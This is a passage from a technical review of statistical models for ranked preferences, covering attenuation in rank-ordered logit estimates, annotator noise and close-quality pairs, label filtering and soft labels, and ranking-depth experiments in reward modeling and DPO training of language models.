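where $H$ is an increasing function. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function for $H$, which may be the wrong curve, but a larger gap still means a more lopsided pair. The Plackett-Luce loss is more exposed because it relies on what happens to the remaining options after the winner has gone.

So attenuation is a poor guide to which estimates are better. In this example, full rankings shrink the scores but estimate the relative spacing between options more accurately than first choices do. Multiplying every score by a constant would undo most of the shrinkage.

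The electricity simulation's results are mostly similar. The true coefficients imply that people would pay 1.66 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a well-known supplier. With uniform errors, the average estimates from first choices imply 1.78 cents and those from full rankings imply 1.62. Full rankings also give estimates closer to the true value with normal and logistic errors, but first choices do better with the mixture of normals.

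First-choice estimates of the overall scale can also be biased. In the five-option experiment with normal errors and 500 people, the true coefficients were 1, −1 and 1. First choices overstated their size by about 10%, and full rankings understated it by about 10%. The spread of the full-ranking estimates was only a little over half that of the first-choice estimates. An analyst who assumed that first choices were right would have blamed the whole difference on the lower ranks.

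Full rankings still give more precise estimates throughout. When the errors were Gumbel, full rankings of five options from 100 people gave estimates about as precise as first choices from 300 people. The standard deviations of the three coefficients were 0.143, 0.086 and 0.109 from the full rankings, and 0.146, 0.087 and 0.110 from the first choices.

### Replacing the error distribution

If the Gumbel assumption causes attenuation, a different assumption should reduce it. Nair and colleagues tried the rank-ordered probit, which assumes normally distributed errors. Under this model, the probability of a ranking of $K$ options is an integral over $K-1$ dimensions with no simple formula, which is probably why few researchers had used the model until better approximations became available.

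They first simulated people ranking eight options, with 50 datasets of 500 people for each of four error distributions. When the errors were normal, uniform or logistic, the coefficients shrank much less with the probit than with the logit as more ranks were included. When the errors were Gumbel, the logit's coefficients were stable and the probit's grew.

They then fitted both models, with and without dampening, to two real surveys. In one, which van Dijk had analysed, 91 Dutch students ranked gaming platforms. In the other, operators in Hong Kong gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses. The next table shows how much dampening improved the log likelihood of the full rankings.

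| Survey | Gain from dampening, logit | Gain from dampening, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 students, six platforms | 4.2 (p = 0.08) | 0.9 (p = 0.76) |
| 903 rankings, four buses | 69.7 (p < 0.0001) | 14.2 (p < 0.0001) |

In the bus survey, four-fifths of the apparent benefit of dampening disappeared when the error distribution changed. The probit also fitted both surveys significantly better than the logit. This is good evidence that much of the attenuation in the logit came from the model.

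Nair and colleagues are too confident in concluding from 91 students' rankings that misspecification, not unreliability, "very strongly" explains the attenuation. The probit's dampening estimates still suggested that lower ranks were less reliable, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate loss. In their own simulation, the probit's coefficients grow with depth if the true errors are Gumbel, which could hide a real loss of reliability. The logit has the opposite bias, making lower ranks look too noisy if the errors are normal, so it would be safer to treat the two results as rough bounds.

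The loss that remained in the bus survey is more convincing because the sample is larger, but it doesn't prove that the ranking was careless. The models use one set of coefficients for all operators, although some operators may care most about fuel costs and others about range. These differences can look like noise at the bottom of a ranking, as they did in the Irish polls.

Dampening had opposite effects on the two ends of the bus rankings. The next table gives log likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better.

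| Model | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −929 | −1,142 |
| Logit with dampening | −869 | −1,161 |
| Probit | −879 | −1,135 |
| Probit with dampening | −867 | −1,147 |

Dampening improves predictions of the favourite, especially in the logit, but worsens predictions of the least-liked bus. It also worsens predictions of last place in the students' rankings. A dampened model treats the later stages as more random, so it spreads its predictions for last place too evenly. The models were evaluated on the same data they were fitted to, so this comparison is only informal. The results do agree with Castelein and colleagues' finding that some people become accurate again near the bottom of a ranking, and they matter to a developer who needs a reward model to recognise bad responses.

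The cause of the attenuation may not matter much for predicting favourites. On new simulated data, the plain logit's predictions of first choices got worse as it used more ranks, unless the errors were Gumbel. The dampened models' predictions improved with more ranks under every error distribution. None of the simulated people was careless, so dampening was correcting for a wrong assumption about the error distribution. A low dampening parameter can therefore be useful in training without being reliable evidence about the annotators.

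### Doing without an error distribution

In 2014, Yan and Yoo proposed distinguishing noisy rankings from a wrong statistical model by using an estimator that assumed no particular error distribution. If people ranked consistently, its results would be stable at every ranking depth, so any remaining instability would suggest that they did not. Five years later they had such an estimator, but it could not provide this test.

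*Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) chooses the coefficients whose scores put as many pairs of options as possible in the order people ranked them. The method doesn't use the sizes of the gaps between scores. It assumes only that people are more likely to rank the higher-scoring of two options above the lower-scoring one. It recovers the relative sizes of the coefficients but not their overall scale. It also requires one attribute, such as price, to vary continuously over a wide range.

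For full rankings, the assumption holds under the logit, the probit and most models that let tastes vary between people. It also holds when lower choices are noisier, as long as each choice is at least slightly informative and none is less noisy than the one before. Under those conditions, swapping two options so that the better one comes first always makes the ranking more likely.

Estimating preferences from first choices alone requires stronger assumptions, because the data contain no comparisons between the options that weren't chosen. In simulations with four options that had different amounts of noise, the estimator's bias on one coefficient was about 22% with first choices, 8% with the top two ranks and practically zero with full rankings. These results support trusting the full rankings when their estimates disagree with those from first choices, which is the opposite of the usual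 advice.

It is also why the method can't test reliability. If its estimates change with depth, that may be because the first-choice version is less robust. Yan and Yoo say that a valid test would need a method that is equally robust at every depth, which they leave to future research. More flexible conventional models don't solve the problem either. In one of their simulations, a logit with varying tastes had a small bias when fitted to first choices and a bias of over 13% when fitted to full rankings, even though the simulated rankings were perfectly reliable.

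This method is robust, but halving its error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate. Under further assumptions, a smoothed version that replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a gradual curve needs just less than six times as much.

### Experiments that could settle it

All the studies above compare how well different models fit existing rankings. Experiments could distinguish between the explanations with far fewer assumptions.

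The simplest test uses the pairwise formula from above. If people rank by sorting one set of perceived scores, the probability that they put C above D is the same whether they rank A, B, C and D or see only C and D. This holds for any error distribution, and even if people have different tastes, as long as the experimenter assigns them to the two formats at random. Extra noise at the lower stages makes the two probabilities differ.

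In the running example, where C scores one point more than D, 73% of people choose C when they see only that pair. If later choices have a dampening parameter of 0.5, only 64% put C above D in a full ranking. For A and B, the share who prefer A barely changes, from 73% in the pair to 72% in the ranking, because the first choice usually determines which of them ranks higher. An experiment would need about 370 answers in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop for C and D at the 5% level. That is a small number for a developer who already collects thousands of rankings.

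A difference could also arise because seeing an excellent answer changes how people judge two poor ones. To test this, a third group could see all four responses but compare only C and D. If their answers match those of the people who saw only two responses, the effort of ranking is probably the cause. If they match the full rankings, the cause is probably the presence of the better responses.

Asking the same person to rank the same set twice helps distinguish unusual tastes, which produce the same order again, from guessing, which often doesn't. People also change their minds about two responses that are nearly equal, so to show that low rank causes the inconsistency, the experiment must also repeat the same pair on its own. In the running example, if all errors are independent each time, people order C and D the same way on both occasions 61% of the time when they see only the pair, and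 54% of the time within a full ranking. Detecting that difference takes about 780 repeated answers in each format, so this experiment is more expensive than the first one.

| Comparison | If lower choices are careless | If only the error distribution is wrong | If only tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit estimates from first choices and full rankings | Differ | Differ | Usually differ |
| Share putting C above D, alone and within a ranking | Differs | Same | Same |
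| One person's order of C and D on two occasions | Less stable within a ranking | Equally stable in both formats | Stable in both formats if taste decides it |

If the second ranking in a repeat test comes too soon, people may remember the first. They may also still be learning the task. In a food survey with 18 choices between meals, Castelein and colleagues estimated that 17% to 27% of respondents answered at random for their first five or six choices on average. The percentage depended on how the survey presented health information. Researchers who tested only the first few tasks would mistake this early randomness for permanent noise. Mixing first and second showings throughout the session, and changing the order between annotators, would reduce the problem.

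### Whether this applies to reward models

The problem remains when a neural network replaces the linear formula, because the network makes the scores more flexible but the usual losses still assume logistic choice probabilities. If annotators' errors have another distribution, a reward model trained with the Plackett-Luce loss can show attenuation even when annotators rank every response carefully. Fitting a separate multiplier at each stage would then give values below 1, as it did for Yan and Yoo's simulated people. Testing the multipliers on rankings not used to train the network protects against overfitting, but not against the wrong error distribution.

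The sizes of the effects are harder to apply to reward models. Yan and Yoo's experiments have three to five options and a few coefficients, which are correctly assumed to be the same for everyone. A reward model scores nine long answers using millions of parameters, and most reward models assign a response the same score for every annotator. Yan and Yoo found that the effect shrinks when the true scores are large compared with the errors, so it should be smaller for rankings of responses that differ clearly in quality than for rankings of responses that are nearly equal.

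The argument that first choices preserve the right probabilities applies only partly to reward models. A flexible enough network could match the first-choice shares in every set of responses it was trained on. But most prompts have only a few annotators, so the network has to learn from similar responses to other prompts. It also has to give a response the same score whatever the alternatives are. If the statistical model is wrong about the errors, scores that fit the first choices in one set may not fit those in another. In the example with X, Y and Z, the scores that fit first choices exaggerated the gap between the two weaker options relative to the gap between the top two.

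The all-pairs loss should be less sensitive to the error distribution than the Plackett-Luce loss, because it doesn't condition on who won the earlier stages. This is a reason to use it even though the efficiency results mostly favoured Plackett-Luce. A developer could also replace the logistic curve for each pair with a normal one, which needs no difficult integral, and check whether the scores change much. Another option, based on Yan and Yoo's smoothed estimator, is to replace the logarithm in the pairwise loss with a bounded curve, so that one badly misordered pair could not have a very large effect on the loss. Their proofs assume a linear score, so they don't guarantee that this would work for a neural network.

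## Annotators' errors on AI responses: low rank or close quality

The evidence on attenuation comes from voters and survey respondents, who weren't reading long chatbot answers. An annotator who misorders the two worst of seven responses may have run out of patience, or the two may be almost equally good, in which case a fresh annotator would find them just as hard to order. Impatience would justify giving the pair less weight because of its rank. Close quality can occur at any rank and may need no correction, because the Bradley-Terry model already assigns a high probability of error to close pairs.

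### Where the close pairs are

If seven responses to a prompt have qualities drawn at random from a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, the second 0.76 and the third 0.35. The fourth is on average at the mean, and the fifth, sixth and seventh are 0.35, 0.76 and 1.35 below it. The expected gaps between adjacent ranks, from best to worst, are therefore 0.59, 0.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.59 standard deviations.

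Quality may also be skewed. If a few responses are excellent and the rest are mediocre, a simple model is an exponential distribution, in which the expected gap between ranks $i$ and $i+1$ is $1/i$ standard deviations. If most responses are good and a few are terrible, the same gaps appear in reverse order. The next table converts these gaps into error rates, assuming that one standard deviation equals two points of score and that errors depend only on the gap.

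| Neighbours | Gap, normal | Wrong order | Gap, a few excellent | Wrong order | Gap, a few terrible | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.59 | 23% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.17 | 42% |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.40 | 31% | 0.50 | 27% | 0.20 | 40% |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.35 | 33% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.25 | 38% |
| 4th and 5th | 0.35 | 33% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.33 | 34% |
| 5th and 6th | 0.40 | 31% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.50 | 27% |
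| 6th and 7th | 0.59 | 23% | 0.17 | 42% | 1.00 | 12% |

(The error rates are for gaps of exactly the average size. Real gaps vary, which makes the differences between rows smaller.)

In the normal case, the middle of the ranking is hardest, and the worst response is as easy to spot as the best. A weight that falls steadily with rank would therefore be lowest for the last pair, which is one of the two most reliable. When only a few responses are excellent, as might happen with a hard maths problem that most attempts get wrong, errors rise at every step down the ranking, and a developer could easily mistake this pattern for annotator fatigue. When only a few responses are terrible, picking the best is close to guesswork and picking the worst is easy, so truncation would keep the least reliable choice and discard the most reliable one.

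In all three cases, every pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, so equal weights are correct. Weighting pairs by the gap makes sense only if annotators do worse on close pairs than the logistic curve predicts, or if some of their labels on clear pairs are plain mistakes.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's annotators, about 40 contractors, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. At Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites both figures as evidence that preference data contain many incorrect or ambiguous labels.

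Agreement rates can make annotators look less accurate than they are. If two people independently pick the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. When every pair is equally hard, 63% agreement means that each person is right about 75% of the time. Agreement would also be 63% if 26% of the pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses. So between 25% and 37% of the labels favour the worse response, depending on how the difficulty is spread. We can't tell from the overall rate where in a ranking those labels are.

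Ratings in a recent dataset appear to contain far less error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.967, with a low of 0.939. But two people's ratings can correlate highly because they agree about which responses are good and which are bad, even if they disagree about close ones. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.967 leaves each rating with an error of about 0.18 standard deviations. If one person ranked seven responses as varied as the 300, they would then put two adjacent responses separated by an average gap in the wrong order about 9% of the time in the middle of the ranking and about 1% of the time at either end. Responses to a single prompt probably vary less, so the real error rates would be higher.

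Measured agreement also depends on how close calls are handled. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found only slight agreement, after correcting for chance, in most of its comparisons between judges. Zheng and colleagues reported about 80% agreement between language models and crowd workers when they left out ties and inconsistent answers, but about 60% when they included them. The drop is consistent with errors clustering in close pairs, although allowing ties also gives two judges another way to disagree.

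No published study seems to break down agreement on AI responses by rank position. The closest evidence is from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how consistent people are with themselves. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side, ranked them, and then rated each one from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Across all pairs of models, the share that the ratings and rankings put in the same order was 57 percentage points higher than the share they put in reverse order.

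Kirk and colleagues also measured how often the top two and the top three matched in the correct order. Matching a longer list is harder even if every rank is equally reliable, so this doesn't test the reliability of the lower ranks. Someone guessing would match the favourite one time in four, the top two one time in 12, and the top three one time in 24.

To separate the effects of rank and close quality, a study would compare pairs with the same quality gap at different ranks. Two annotators would rank the same responses, and other people's judgements would determine each pair's gap and position. If the two annotators agreed less about half-point gaps at the bottom than at the top, rank would affect agreement independently of the gap. Taking the positions from either annotator's ranking would bring back the selection bias that affects adjacent pairs.

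### One set of rankings, analysed three ways

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the lower ranks changed their results. Each participant ranked the models after four conversations on different topics, for about 2,100 rankings in total. The generic model was a version of Meta's Llama. Two others were the same model with extra training on human preferences, one using preferences pooled across people and the other adapted to the individual. The fourth received information about the user in its prompt.

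They fitted first choices alone, then full rankings with the rank-ordered logit, then full rankings with Plackett-Luce. The last two are the same statistical model, but the Plackett-Luce analysis excluded conversations with technical errors, while the other analyses adjusted for them. The table gives each model's odds of being preferred to the generic model. The last column was calculated from the published Plackett-Luce scores.

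| Model | First choices | Rank-ordered logit | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| Trained for the individual | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Told about the user in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.8 |

Kirk and colleagues call the conclusions "substantively identical", and the order of the models is the same in every column. But adding the lower ranks shrank the advantage of the two trained models by 44% and 37% on the log scale used for scores, so attenuation also occurs in judgements of AI systems.

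The prompted model's disadvantage, however, grew slightly. If people's choices had only become noisier at lower ranks, all three effects should have moved towards zero. The first-choice estimate for the prompted model is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.93), so chance could explain some of the difference. The trained models may also have divided people. They wrote longer and more flattering answers, and if some participants loved this and others hated it, the models would have collected more first and last places than a single score can explain.

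The lower ranks made the estimates more precise by about as much as theory predicts for four options. For the individually trained model, the interval on the log scale was 37% narrower with full rankings. But the estimated effect also shrank by the same proportion, so the evidence that people preferred this model to the generic one was no stronger. The lower ranks helped most with the prompted model, which people ranked first least often. Its estimated effect went from about three standard errors below zero to more than six.

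These rankings can't show whether annotators' errors come from low rank or from close quality. Each person had their own conversations, so no two people ranked the same four transcripts, and there is no independent measure of how close the transcripts were in quality.

### Estimating the gap with reward models

Several methods weight or filter comparisons by the estimated quality gap between the replies and ignore rank. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired chatbot replies that people judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each model saw the data in a different random order. They measured the strength of each preference by subtracting the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaging the difference over the ten models.

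For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected reply higher even after training on the annotator's label. A quarter is also the lower end of the range implied by 63% agreement, so most of these labels could be ordinary close calls.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 96% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 weakest. In one pair near zero, a user wants an outdoor running routine, and both replies only ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind.

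They also split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than chance, and flipping the labels in those tenths made the data useful. Random errors would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the errors were systematic. A method that picks out the labels it disagrees with will find a group that looks reversed, even if every label in it was random.

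Their remedies were to flip the suspect labels or soften them, and to add a margin that asks for a larger score gap on stronger pairs. A common form of margin loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m),$$

where $m$ is the pair's estimated strength. GPT-4 judged that language models trained with these reward models responded much better to harmful prompts than the standard version did. The improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

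Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used a simpler method: discarding close pairs. They trained one reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the two answers' scores, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting language model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers.

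| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

These are large gains from discarding data, but they are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues tried keeping several different shares of the pairs for each model and reported the best result. They found the best trade-off when keeping 50% to 60% of the pairs. Keeping fewer generally made results worse, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

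The reward models trained on pairs with large gaps were no more accurate on test pairs than those trained on random subsets. Their predicted accuracy was higher, which Lin and colleagues count as an improvement, but training only on clear pairs could just make a model more confident. Sorting by the absolute gap also keeps pairs in which the first reward model scored the annotator's rejected response much higher, which are the pairs that Wang and colleagues flipped.

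Both studies estimate quality gaps using reward models trained on the labels in question. If annotators were careless when ordering the lowest-ranked responses, the models would learn smaller gaps between those responses, and weighting by gap would partly reproduce weighting by rank.

### Asking annotators about the gap

Annotators can also rate how much better one response is than the other. They did so on a scale for HelpSteer2-Preference, an Nvidia dataset, and its developers tried multiplying each pair's loss by the rated strength. This gives pairs with stronger preferences more weight in training, but it doesn't specify how large the gap between the two responses' rewards should be.

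Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn the answer into a soft label $z$ between 0 and 1 and use the loss

$$-z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

"Slightly better" becomes a label of 0.75, and annotators should choose it when they think 75% of people would prefer A. A tie becomes 0.5. An ordinary label always pushes the two scores further apart, whereas a label of 0.75 stops pushing when the gap reaches 1.1 points, and a tie pulls the scores together. The method uses close pairs that others discard. For example, Llama 3's developers collected four levels of preference, treated the top two as the same, and dropped the others.

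The theory assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% do, yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.16. With ties allowed, 60% of annotators could answer "better" and 40% "the same", which gives the same average of 0.8 but a variance of 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels that meet this condition leave the expected loss unchanged and give a model less opportunity to fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and replacing some of the clear pairs with ties also helped.

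An annotator ranking responses could mark each one as "clearly better" than the next, "slightly better" or "the same". Soft labels would then allow the reward model to train on ties like those that InstructGPT's team dropped.

### Ranking comparisons by agreement

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use Plackett-Luce in an unusual way. They rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and the "score" of a comparison is the gap between its two responses. A dummy item with a score of zero always comes last. A ranking of one comparison plus the dummy has probability

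$$\frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}}+1},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. With several comparisons, the loss also encourages larger gaps for stronger preferences. It uses only the order of the strengths, so nobody has to decide how many points "slightly better" is worth.

They tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per comparison from 227 crowd workers. Ranking by how many of the four judgements agreed scored 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the strength that annotators stated gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time, which assumes that people decide faster when the choice is clear, did poorly, perhaps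 because the workers also had to fill in reasons and other ratings.

Agreement between annotators was the best signal but also the most expensive, because measuring it takes more than one judgement per comparison. Four judgements of one pair cost as much as single judgements of four pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues compared methods on the same data, so their result doesn't show that paying for repeated judgements is better than paying for judgements of more pairs.

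### Dropping suspected errors

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use a method called SelectiveRM to look for labels that conflict with those of similar responses. It matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. A match is good if the label is close to the prediction and the labelled response is similar in meaning to the one the prediction was made for. SelectiveRM has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the worst matches and trains the reward model on the rest.

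Pan and colleagues tested this on ratings of single responses after deliberately flipping some of the training labels. The next table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test data.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best earlier method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Earlier methods already achieved most of the gain over standard training. The best fraction to keep was roughly the share of correct labels, which the researchers knew because they had set the error rate. With real data, a developer has to estimate that share, and the estimates are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues used an existing error-detection tool, which flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences. The tool is probably flagging close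 calls as well as mistakes, because a dataset of two-way choices with 48% of its labels wrong would be nearly worthless.

### When a small gap is a real disagreement

All of these methods can confuse an error with a minority opinion. Suppose 70% of the labels for a pair favour A. The other 30% could be mistakes by people who prefer A, or they could come from people who sincerely prefer B. These two cases produce identical labels but require different treatment. If the minority is sincere, the correct Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85 points. A filter that deletes half of the minority's labels raises the gap to 1.54, and one that deletes them all raises it without limit.

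Some evidence does suggest that individual judges have difficulty choosing. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. It gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but for fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Differences in taste between judges can't explain this inconsistency, because there was only one judge, so at least some close pairs are just hard to call. Participants in *PRISM-X* also contradicted themselves nearly a third of the time, when their ratings and rankings didn't give the same favourite.

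Other results fit either reading. Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models did better on the original validation labels than models trained on corrected labels, which they interpret as the standard models fitting noise. But the same result would occur if the original labels expressed real preferences that the corrections removed. GPT-4's agreement with the corrections doesn't show which explanation is right, because its judgements may simply reflect the majority's taste. HH-RLHF also mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reply can win on one and lose on the other without any annotator making a mistake.

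The agreement signal in *ResponseRank* has the same ambiguity, since a two-two split can come from four indifferent people or from two pairs with strong, opposite preferences. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are. That condition doesn't hold for a minority with unusual but stable tastes. Their experiments couldn't reveal this problem because every label they flipped was a deliberate error.

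Soft labels handle sincere disagreement better. With a soft label of $z=0.7$, the loss is lowest at the correct reward gap of 0.85, and the minority preference still counts. Deleting or flipping labels requires evidence of actual mistakes, which developers could get by asking annotators the same question twice. If 30% of labels are random slips, an annotator will give the same answer both times only 58% of the time.

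## Training experiments: what the bottom of a ranking adds

A ranking of the worst responses is worth collecting only if the reward model's user needs it, even when the ranking is perfectly reliable. The model's errors on these responses affect a developer who keeps the best of several outputs differently from one who uses reinforcement learning.

### Which scores matter

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write A, B, C or D, whose true scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. A developer could generate all four and keep the one with the highest score. Or the developer could use reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of response $y$ and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability

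$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The next table shows the average true score the developer gets when the reward model makes different errors. Without any training or selection, the average is 0.5.

| Reward model's error | Keeping the best of the four | Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Swaps the scores of A and B | 1 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
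| Swaps the scores of C and D | 2 | 1.44 | 1.83 |
| Gives D a score of 3 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.61 |

Ranking C and D in the wrong order does almost no harm, even in reinforcement learning, because the trained model rarely writes either. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a general formula in which errors on the best outputs matter exponentially more than errors on the worst, and concludes that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks high-quality outputs accurately. The last row of the table shows that poor outputs must also score below the good ones, because overrating D does more damage than any mistake about the order of A and B.

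The formula describes the result of training, however. During training, the algorithm compares the language model's current responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) stresses that the reward model scores only these responses. If the language model answers a hard prompt with something like C or D nearly every time, the order of C and D is nearly all the algorithm can learn from. A reward model that gave both the same score would provide no guidance until the language model happened to write something like A or B.

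Picking the best of $N$ outputs also depends on how the reward model scores bad ones, because a larger sample has more chances to include a bad output with a high score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, a larger sample helps at first and then hurts. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at a sample size of roughly

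$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a one-point difference in means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that happens at about seven samples. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it takes about 3,000 samples.

Both uses therefore need a reward model that reliably scores poor responses below good ones. First choices already train it to do this, because the denominator of the first-choice loss includes every losing response. The lower ranks add the order of the losing responses, which should matter most early in reinforcement learning. An experiment on ranking length can easily confound the benefit of including a poor response with the benefit of knowing its rank among the losers.

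### Adding a response or ordering the losers

Most of the relevant experiments don't train a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, or something close to it. DPO trains the language model on preferences directly, and the score of a response is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is positive if training has made the response more likely. Putting this score into the first-choice, Plackett-Luce or all-pairs loss gives a way to train a language model on rankings.

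Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, ran an early test with LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They started with Anthropic's pairs of chatbot replies and added a third reply to each pair, from either Alpaca, a fairly weak model, or ChatGPT. A reward model ranked the three replies. Their method combines a version of the Plackett-Luce loss with ordinary training to imitate the top reply, and uses each reply's average log probability per token as its score. In one comparison, they removed every stage of the ranking loss except the first. The next table shows the average score, out of 100, that a different reward model gave the trained model's replies.

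| Source of the third reply | Original pairs only | Three replies, first choice only | Three replies, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.4 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT | 55.4 | 67.8 | 68.0 |

Adding the third reply improved the score by 2.8 or 12.4 points, while ordering the two losers improved it by 0.6 or 0.2. Song and colleagues take this as confirmation that the full ranking helps, but the differences are small for a single comparison. Removing another part of the method, which adjusted the loss for the size of quality gaps, lowered the score by 0.3 with Alpaca's replies and raised it by 0.4 with ChatGPT's.

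Even the benefit of the third reply may have little to do with ranking. ChatGPT's replies were often better than both originals, so they gave the model better examples to imitate. When LLaMA was trained only to imitate the top reply, with no ranking loss, it scored 48.8 using the original pairs and 63.8 once ChatGPT's replies were added.

Poor replies may be useful too. Song and colleagues extended the rankings to four replies and found that adding one from Alpaca and one from Curie, an older and weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They suggest that varied bad examples show a model what to avoid. This supports including some poor replies, but they didn't test whether the order of those replies mattered.

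### Keeping one, two, three or four ranks

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing truncated rankings with full ones. Tang and Feng generated five responses to each prompt, had a Skywork reward model rank them, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top one, two, three or four ranks. The top four ranks amount to a full ranking, because only one response is left. The responses were the same in every setting, so using more ranks did not add text.

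The tests were AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems. In both, a GPT model judges the trained model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Ranks kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
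| 1 | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Using two ranks gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, and using three gave the best score on Arena-Hard. The differences in the last two columns are within the margin of error. The standard errors in the length-controlled column are only about 0.3 points, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the rise and fall there, but variation between training runs could.

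Tang and Feng suggest that ordering the remaining candidates gets harder further down, which adds noise or burdens annotators. The rankings came from a reward model that scored each response separately, not from annotators, so close scores could explain the result but fatigue can't.

The loss function is another possible cause of the decline after two ranks. These four models used a loss based on a variant of the Mallows model, and the number of ranks kept determines which pairs it compares. With responses A to E in ranked order, keeping one rank compares A with each of the other four. Keeping two compares A with B, and B with C, D and E. A full ranking compares only neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E), with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Longer rankings therefore drop the direct comparisons between the best response and the clearly worse ones, which could cause the decline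 even if every rank is reliable.

Tang and Feng also tested the Plackett-Luce loss, which keeps all the earlier comparisons when it adds a stage, but only with one or two ranks. Adding the second rank lowered three of the four results. The length-controlled win rate fell from 41.3% to 40.1%, the ordinary win rate from 48.1% to 47.7%, and the win rate on prompts like those used in training from 64.6% to 64.0%. The Arena-Hard result rose from 35.6% to 35.8%. Their conclusion that two ranks generally beat one therefore depends on the Mallows loss.

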